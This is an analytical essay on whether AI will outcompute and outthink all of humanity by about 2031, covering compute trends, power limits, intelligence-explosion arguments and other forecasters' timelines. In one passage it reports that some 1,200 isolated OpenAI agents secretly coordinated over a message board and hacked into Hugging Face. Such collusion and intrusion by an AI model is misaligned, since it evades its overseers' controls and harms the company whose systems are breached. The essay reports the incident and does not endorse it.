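t = d × log₂(N × b / C)

where d is the doubling time, N the number of people, b the FLOP/s per brain and C the present total for AI. The base-2 logarithm of 157 is 7.3, so AI needs 7.3 more doublings. At nine months each, they take five and a half years, until mid-2032.

Musk's latest date is July 2031. To meet it, the stock of chips would have to double every seven and a half months, or roughly triple every year. It did triple in 2025, and Epoch AI earlier estimated a seven-month doubling time for the whole period since 2022. On the middle brain estimate, then, his date needs growth only a little faster than the present trend. Other brain estimates give very different dates:

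| FLOP/s to match one brain | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10^14 | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 10^15 | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10^16 | 2033 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 10^17 | 2035 | 2037 | 2040 |

Changing the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by eight to thirteen years, far more than changing the growth rate does within the middle row. Smaller choices also matter because the forecast is so close to its deadline. Counting chips at their peak 8-bit speed doubles AI's total and moves the middle estimate from mid-2032 to September 2031. Counting only installed chips then delays it by about three months.

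If processing power is the measure, the same figures put the biological share of intelligence at 99.8% at the end of 2025 and 99.4% at the end of 2026, on the middle estimate. Musk is right that the share shrinks every month. He expects it to fall below 1% eventually, but that would not happen until AI had 99 times humanity's total, five years after first matching it.

### Electricity, chips and money

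All these dates assume steady exponential growth, but growth has already slowed. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips, and have grown 2.5-fold per year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Electricity is the hardest limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, in data centres with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 8.3 billion needed to match humanity at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain would draw about 9 terawatts. The world's power stations generate about 3.5 terawatts on average, and 8.3 billion human brains at 20 watts each use 0.17 terawatts.

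More efficient chips would help. But for AI to overtake all human brains in computing using a tenth of the world's present electricity, data centres would need to do 26 times as much computing per watt by mid-2032, an improvement of about 80% a year. Nvidia's B300 came out three years after the H100 but uses only about 21% less power per 8-bit operation, judging by Epoch AI's list of chips. Newer chips gain more when they switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, but each operation then does less, so counting a 4-bit operation as equal to an 8-bit one would make the comparison with brains more favourable to AI.

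Musk's fourth premise matters so much because if Earth can't supply enough power for AI chips to outcompute all human brains, the power has to come from space. Launching 9 terawatts of data centres would take about 90 years at 100 gigawatts a year, or nine years at a terawatt a year. Even the lower rate requires 5,000 flights a year carrying 200 tons each, or almost 14 a day, whereas SpaceX launched fewer than 200 rockets in 2025. Orbital data centres might matter later, but they can't make AI chips outcompute all human brains by 2031 unless chips also become far more efficient.

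Chip factories also limit growth. TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most of the world's advanced AI chips, gets about a third of its revenue from them, according to Morgan (2026), *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*. If it made only AI chips, its production of them would roughly triple, which is 1.6 doublings, or 14 months of growth at the current rate. Further growth would have to come from new factories and better designs. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that customers were still asking for more. Demand is not holding production back. Nvidia's data centre revenue rose 117% in a year even though supply remained a concern, according to Kelly (2026), *‘Now, compute is revenue’*. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that the use of AI is growing much faster than the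 capacity to run it.

Paying for the chips would be nearly as hard as powering them. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. A dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, so for computing to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must rise 1.9-fold. At that rate, spending would reach about $36 trillion a year by mid-2032, nearly a third of what the world economy produces today. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined investment of the largest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing investment at this rate, they need to borrow, raise money from investors, or earn far more from AI.

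Market researchers expect much slower growth. IDC forecasts that yearly investment in AI infrastructure will grow from $318 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion by 2029, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. That is 33% growth a year. At that rate, with the same improvement in chips, the crossing at 10^15 would come in about 2035. IDC's forecast looks low, since spending is already near $1 trillion by Epoch AI's broader count. But Epoch AI also concludes that computing at the leading companies can't keep growing at its present rate unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

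The world's AI chips are therefore unlikely to outcompute all human brains by the end of 2031 if a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, even though the trend line comes close. If a brain needs 10^14, matching all human brains would take 0.9 terawatts with today's technology, a quarter of the world's electricity, so it would also require a large gain in efficiency. If it needs 10^13, matching them would take about 90 gigawatts, less than twice what all the AI chips that exist at the end of 2026 would use, and the chips will likely pass that level within a year or two.

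### Why cheaper AI does not count as more hardware

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling much faster than the price of chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it was falling about 13-fold per year on average. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

The 13-fold figure already includes the gain from cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by the growth in chips would count that gain twice. Dividing it by 1.3 first leaves about tenfold for better software and smaller models. Multiplying that by the 2.5-fold annual growth in chips gives 25-fold growth a year, and at that rate AI would overtake humanity around the middle of 2028.

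Counting more efficient algorithms as added computation mixes two different quantities. If engineers find a way to answer a question with a tenth of the computation, the world's chips still do the same number of operations per second. Humanity's side of the comparison is measured in operations, so AI's side has to be as well. Counting "effective" operations for AI would require doing the same for people, since a good method also reduces the thought a mathematician needs for each proof.

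The 13-fold figure also describes the cost of abilities that AI already has. If last year's answers cost a thirteenth as much, a company can run thirteen times as many copies of last year's model for the same money, but they may all fail at the same tasks. Cheaper AI does make Musk's wider forecast more plausible, because companies can use some of the savings to train and run better models. That is an argument about what AI can do, and it doesn't depend on how AI's operations compare with the brain's.

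### Whether processing power measures intelligence

The main objection is to the first premise, because much of the world's processing power does little that anyone would call thinking. The five best-equipped AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest ran smaller models or systems that choose advertisements and posts, such as the one behind Instagram's feed, but those chips still count towards the total that is compared with human brains.

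Processing power is a poor guide to human abilities too. About a billion people were alive in 1800, so humanity had roughly an eighth of its present processing power. People can now do far more together than an eightfold increase in brains would explain.

Operations per second are an imperfect measure even of a chip's value for AI. A chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips, so faster memory can make it more useful without raising its peak speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. No comparable index of capacity exists for brains.

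Defenders of the premise can reply that compute has predicted the abilities of AI remarkably well. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each predicted text it had not seen. The error fell smoothly as the compute used for training grew, in proportion to

C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute. Each doubling lowered the error by about 3%, over many orders of magnitude. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the expectation that larger training runs produce more able models, and mostly they have. Epoch AI calls the growth of compute the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier.

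Kaplan's result is good evidence that more compute makes a better model, but it concerns the compute used to train one model, whereas the comparison with human brains adds up every AI chip in the world, including those in thousands of unconnected systems. Error also falls much more slowly than compute grows. By Kaplan's formula, 157 times as much training compute lowers the error by only 22%. A small drop in error can bring large new abilities, but the formula doesn't identify the point at which a model matches the intelligence of one person, let alone eight billion.

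If AI chips did outcompute all human brains, a lack of hardware would no longer be a possible reason to think that AI cannot match humanity. The world would have enough hardware, in Carlsmith's sense, to run one digital mind per person, each able to do whatever a human brain can do. To match humanity, somebody would still have to write or train the software, and the digital minds would have to work together at least as well as people do.

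Musk's forecast could still come true if the chips fell short in 2031. AI proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, when all the world's chips together had less than 1% of humanity's processing power, on the middle estimate. If better software could match a brain with 10^13 FLOP/s, rather than the 10^15 Carlsmith expected, the chips on sale by mid-2027 would be enough to run one artificial mind per person.

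## Whether AI could go from beating one person to beating everyone in about four years

Even with enough chips for one artificial mind per person, somebody would have to create those minds and get them to work together. Musk expects AI to surpass any single person in 2027 and everyone combined in about 2031, which leaves about four years for this work. Both dates have moved later over time, but the interval between them has changed less. It was four years in his post of March 2024, three in Riyadh that October and about four again at Davos.

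### The argument for a short gap

An argument for so short a gap needs four premises:

1. Once one AI system equals the best person at every intellectual task, its owner can run millions of copies.
2. The copies think faster than people and share what they learn.
3. They do AI research, so each generation of AI is better than the last.
4. These gains outrun the bottlenecks, such as slow experiments and ideas that get harder to find.

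Musk has said little in support of any of them. His remarks on chips and electricity support the first, because copies need hardware. He has claimed since 2017 that progress is exponential, but this assumes the fourth. In November 2026 he wrote "Welcome to the singularity", using a term for the third, but he was describing driving software.

Other people have supplied the rest of the argument, and its core dates back to 1965. That year, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful modern version. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

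### A million copies of one mind

The safest premise is that an AI able to match one person could be copied many times. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert AI researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of these researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But the first system to equal the best person at everything may cost much more to run, in which case the same chips could run fewer copies.

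The number of copies would have to grow another 8,300-fold, from a million to 8.3 billion, to match the number of people alive. This would take ten years if it grew only as fast as the supply of AI chips, which is 2.5-fold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of AI research effort at 25-fold a year or more, combining 2.5-fold growth in the chips that run models with a tenfold gain from larger and more efficient training. At that rate, an 8,300-fold increase would take 2.8 years. Copying could therefore close the gap within four years only if the models also kept improving very quickly.

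Copies of one model also add less than the same number of different people. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of problems and lacks the ideas that the other 30% require. A million copies will solve the same 70%. Suppose instead that 100 people can each solve a different random 10% of the problems. The chance that all of them fail on a given problem is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, so together they solve nearly all of the problems.

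Real people overlap much more than that. Real copies overlap less, because a model often gives different answers to the same question and developers can give copies different instructions or extra training. But instructions may not remove the blind spots all the copies share.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence from AI research by comparing more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers published in 2026 in four areas, including code generation and automated research. The proposals fell well short of the papers' own level when judged on how closely they matched the papers and how varied they were. The agents were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. Matching is a questionable standard, though, because an agent with a better idea than anyone in the field would score badly.

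### Thinking speed and Amdahl's law

Making researchers ten times faster is more useful than having ten times as many, because members of a larger team have to wait for one another and explain what they have done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares researchers with such a speed-up to people in a time warp, who experience ten days for every day that passes outside.

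How much a project gains from faster thinking depends on how much of it is thinking. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers with several processors. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a ten-month project consists of nine months of thinking and one month of physical experiments. If AI thinks ten times as fast as people, the project takes 1.9 months, making it 5.3 times as fast. If AI thinks 100 times as fast, the project takes 1.09 months. Even if thinking took no time, the experiments would still take a month, so the project could be at most ten times as fast. If the experiments took five of the ten months, it could be at most twice as fast.

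Amdahl's law assumes a fixed set of experiments, but a better thinker might need fewer of them. A five-year drug trial takes people five years too, so the delay alone doesn't keep AI behind humanity. The delay matters most where people have unwritten knowledge from decades of practice, because AI would have to acquire that knowledge from the physical world, no faster than physical processes allow.

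Copies of an AI model can share what they learn more easily than people can. Once developers have trained a lesson into a model, every later copy has it. Copies can also exchange notes while they work, sometimes against their developers' wishes. In 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is alarming, but it is also evidence that copies can pool their findings without a human organiser. But notes are a weak substitute for lasting learning, and a full training run can take three months or more.

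### When each round of progress speeds up the next

AI already does a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Better AI can do more research, but the remaining improvements also take more research to find, so an intelligence explosion may or may not follow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions two easy gains that nobody can make again: removing duplicate text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

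Economists summarise the outcome in a number called the returns to research effort, r. When the total amount of research ever done on AI software doubles, the software's efficiency doubles r times. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient means twice as many AI researchers. Each further doubling of total research then takes as long as the previous one multiplied by

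2^(1 − r)

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and if r is 1.9, 46% less.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied the history of three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited.

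People still do much of the research, so a separate question is whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the condition

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The letter a is the direct effect of more efficient software on the rate of new improvements, and it is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. The letter c is the effect of efficiency on AI's abilities, and b is the effect of those abilities on the rate of new improvements. If a is 0.6, for instance, b × c has to exceed 0.4.

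Cunningham and colleagues then put data into the model, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They find that progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and it seems to be rising. That estimate is compatible with an r above 1 because it measures people working with AI assistants, whereas r describes research without people.

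A shortage of chips for experiments could still slow AI progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more researchers, human or artificial, can make up for such a shortage. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a huge model, but researchers have successfully extrapolated from very small models.

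Amdahl's law applies to training runs as well. If a twelve-month development cycle includes a three-month training run, instant research would make the cycle at most four times as fast. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving one model after its main training.

### Evidence from autumn 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can learn more from each experiment, which would ease this bottleneck. It used eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and defending models against hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Human experts, 24 in all, worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each task. The best human attempt at each task was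 the standard for comparison.

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these best attempts, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

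Other results in the study are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of the computing used, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the AI solutions for novelty, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something. When the researchers withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, as happens in real research, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

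A wider search of about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most efficient tenth of the attempts also found no new ideas. Among attempts at least half as efficient as the experts', most solutions combined methods already published by others. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

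Other evidence comes from OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss is its error on text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

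Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that its best model assigns to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

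AI assistance is only one possible cause of the steep fall in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because OpenAI was making progress in later stages of training instead. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with more than enough chips. If so, loss fell steeply because OpenAI was catching up, and the fall should level off.

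Loss is also a poor guide to the effects of later training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Broader indexes of ability do not show OpenAI's break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer output. So the sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that ability is rising seven times as fast.

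The findings support different conclusions because they concern different parts of AI research. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed, scores come quickly, and cleverly combining known methods is enough to do well. Jaffe and Sherburn found no new idea in the work they checked, so their results don't show whether AI can invent methods once the known ones are used up. OpenAI's loss record reflects the combined effect of human ideas, AI assistance and more chips, so it can improve sharply even if AI invents nothing.

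### The case for much less than four years

The best evidence for a much shorter gap comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute does not explain this. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

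Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be making the researchers much more than twice as productive. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods, so if its pace has doubled without faster growth in compute, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, so without more experiments, labour must be four to nine times as productive. Ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. If such speed-ups compound, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

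If AI would need four years at today's pace to go from beating the best person to beating all of humanity, it would need only about 15 months if the pace rose by the same percentage each month and reached ten times today's after 18 months, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. In some fields, the gap between the best person and everyone together is small. In 1999 a crowd of 50,000 could not beat Kasparov at chess, so a program clearly better than Kasparov was already close to beating everyone.

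But the doubling at Anthropic may not compound. The pseudonymous analyst nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also doubled their pace once, in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models did so in late 2025. If the cause was the same, Anthropic's doubling was a late, one-off gain from a new kind of training. METR's estimate also falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

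### The case for much more than four years

AI could also become extremely good at improving itself without becoming equally good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI software against a benchmark, from the broad abilities that matter in the wider economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones. AI research is done on computers and gives quick, clear feedback, so it could become ten times as fast while progress in surgery or diplomacy still depended on slow experience with patients and governments.

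On the strictest reading of Musk's forecast, AI must surpass humanity in every field, so the date depends on the last field in which it does so. If AI surpassed all human experts in 19 of 20 fields by 2029 but took until 2045 in the last one, it would meet the forecast's threshold in 2045.

The loop could also stall before then. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Even a modest remaining role for people could matter a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the model of Cunningham and colleagues. When AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress sustained itself over most of the plausible range of returns to better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress sustained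 itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

Shortages of chips and electricity would slow progress further. A shortage of data might too, because the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. Davidson, a researcher who has long studied intelligence explosions, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the evidence from Anthropic is a moderate reason to expect one, but that it "could still go either way". Davidson also finds it plausible that a lack of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace.

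With AI progress capped at three times today's pace, Musk's four years would be right if the gap between the best individual and all of humanity is about twelve years of progress at today's pace. No one has measured that gap, and Musk has never estimated it.

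## How other forecasters date the same two thresholds

Few people besides Musk have forecast when AI will surpass the intelligence of all humanity. Most published forecasts concern AGI or an AI that beats the best human experts, so they are easier to compare with his 2027 date than with his 2031 date. Nearly all the forecast dates are later than 2027, some by a year and some by decades.

### How a group of people arrives at a date

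A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and summarises it with the median, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. For a group, the median is the middle answer. If five people say 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2035, but the one very late answer raises the average to almost 2049. Forecasters usually describe the spread with quartiles, the dates by which they see a 25% and a 75% chance.

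Katja Grace and colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. They ask each person for three estimates, such as the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Then they fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50% as the group's forecast.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which the forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. Respondents gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within 45 years, an estimate Musk disputed on Twitter. The survey defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply, respondents gave an even chance within 122 years.

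*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions as logically equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date cannot sensibly be 77 years after the first. The people who answered the second question had already estimated when particular occupations would be automated, including one they expected to be among the last, which may have made them think of the obstacles. The researchers also gave later dates when the question supplied the years and asked for probabilities than when it supplied the probabilities and asked for years.

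*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 in the 2023 edition of the survey, about a year after ChatGPT's release. It had moved by only one year in the previous six. The date for full automation of labour fell by 48 years, to 2116, but was still 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. These answers are now three years old and are weak evidence of what researchers believe after the proofs of November 2026.

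### The heads of AI companies

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, forecasts "powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. In October 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he called it likely if scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer". His date therefore moved later as fast as time passed between January and June, as Musk's often has.

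Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has moved his forecast for AGI earlier. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces his dates through the year. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named compute as the main bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take one. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* two to three years, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. Between April and October, the latest date in his forecast moved about a year and a half earlier.

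*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) mentions Hassabis's "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a model only on what physicists knew in about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. A system that passed would match one of the best physicists in history at his best work, so AGI by his standard is close to the single-person threshold.

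Sam Altman's statements are harder to convert into dates. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days"; three thousand days from then is December 2032. The following June he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived. In July 2026 he said the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). But in a podcast released on 6 December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. The last two remarks contradict each other, so neither is much use as a forecast.

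Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, said in March 2024 that AI would do well on any test people could give it within five years. He added that the date for AGI depends on how one defines it. Passing tests is a lower standard than Musk's, for the reasons that apply to MMLU, yet Huang's date of 2029 is later.

All four men sell AI or the chips it runs on, so they have much the same commercial interest in short timelines as Musk.

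### Forecasters who publish their working

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its members forecast separately and revise their dates several times a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines two of their milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is nearly the same as the single-person threshold.

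In that update, published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their dates for the second milestone about a year and a half earlier. Lifland had put it at 2033 in July 2025 and at January 2035 by the start of 2026, so the April update moved it to about mid-2033.

In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work u times as fast with AI as without it, the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time until an automated coder exists is then

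t = d × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1))

where d is the doubling time and A the speed-up at which the coder would exist. Kokotajlo's estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The present speed-up is very uncertain, however. Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 on average in April, but a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thought that was too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less willing to take part. With a speed-up of 1.04, the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

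Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on speed-ups, company revenue and METR's time horizons gave almost the same date. The group concedes that it may have chosen its inputs with its existing views in mind, although it tried not to look at the results while doing so. It also found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In a discussion of the post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was now less than two and a half years away, which puts it before the spring of 2029.

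Metaculus combines probability distributions, which anyone can submit. Its easier AGI question is when one system will be able to pass a Turing test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and succeed at an old video game. The median moved from June 2028 in an earlier count to September 2027. For the harder question, which also involves assembling a model car, the median is November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036.

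A third question asks how long after the easier AGI the first superintelligence will appear, meaning an AI at least as good as the best humans at any task people could do in 2021. The median is 28 months, with quartiles of 8 and 117. Adding the median to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the harder AGI. Medians of separate questions do not strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the third question, against about 1,900 for the second. Even so, the forecasts seem inconsistent, because a superintelligence by this definition could also assemble a model car, as the harder AGI question requires.

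### Expert panels and sceptics

Experts chosen for their knowledge of AI, rather than their interest in forecasting it, expect much slower progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with "superforecasters", who have exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest AGI figures, from April and May 2026. An AI counts as AGI here if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

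The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so the overall date for an even chance is later. If the answers came from one person, that person's overall chance of AGI by 2039 would be 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. It would reach 50% in about 2057, when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.

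The panel members forecast the date when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, not the date when it arrives, and experts might take years to agree. The panel's first report included a similarly worded question, which asked members what share of the panel would say that progress by the end of 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid was 23%. The report at first presented this as a 23% probability, then changed the wording after criticism, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The average share differs from a probability because, if every member were certain that 23 colleagues in 100 would choose "rapid", the average would be 23% even though nobody expected a majority to choose it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) also objects that even the slow scenario described something close to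 AGI.

The panel's record so far suggests that its dates are too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved a year later. In another round, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

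Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the best-known sceptics, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about the physical world. In October 2024 he said the alternative he favours would take years, if not a decade. Even a decade would mean about 2034, which is earlier than the median expert on the panel predicted. Marcus has bet that AI will not reach certain levels by certain dates, but those bets don't imply a median forecast. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades.

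The forecasts closest to the single-person threshold compare as follows.

| Forecaster | Latest forecast | What AI has to do | Date | Previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | June 2026 | Surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling continues | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Musk | September 2026 | Surpass people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | End of 2027 |
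| Hassabis | October 2026 | Have every cognitive ability of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Before spring 2029 (median) | Slightly later |
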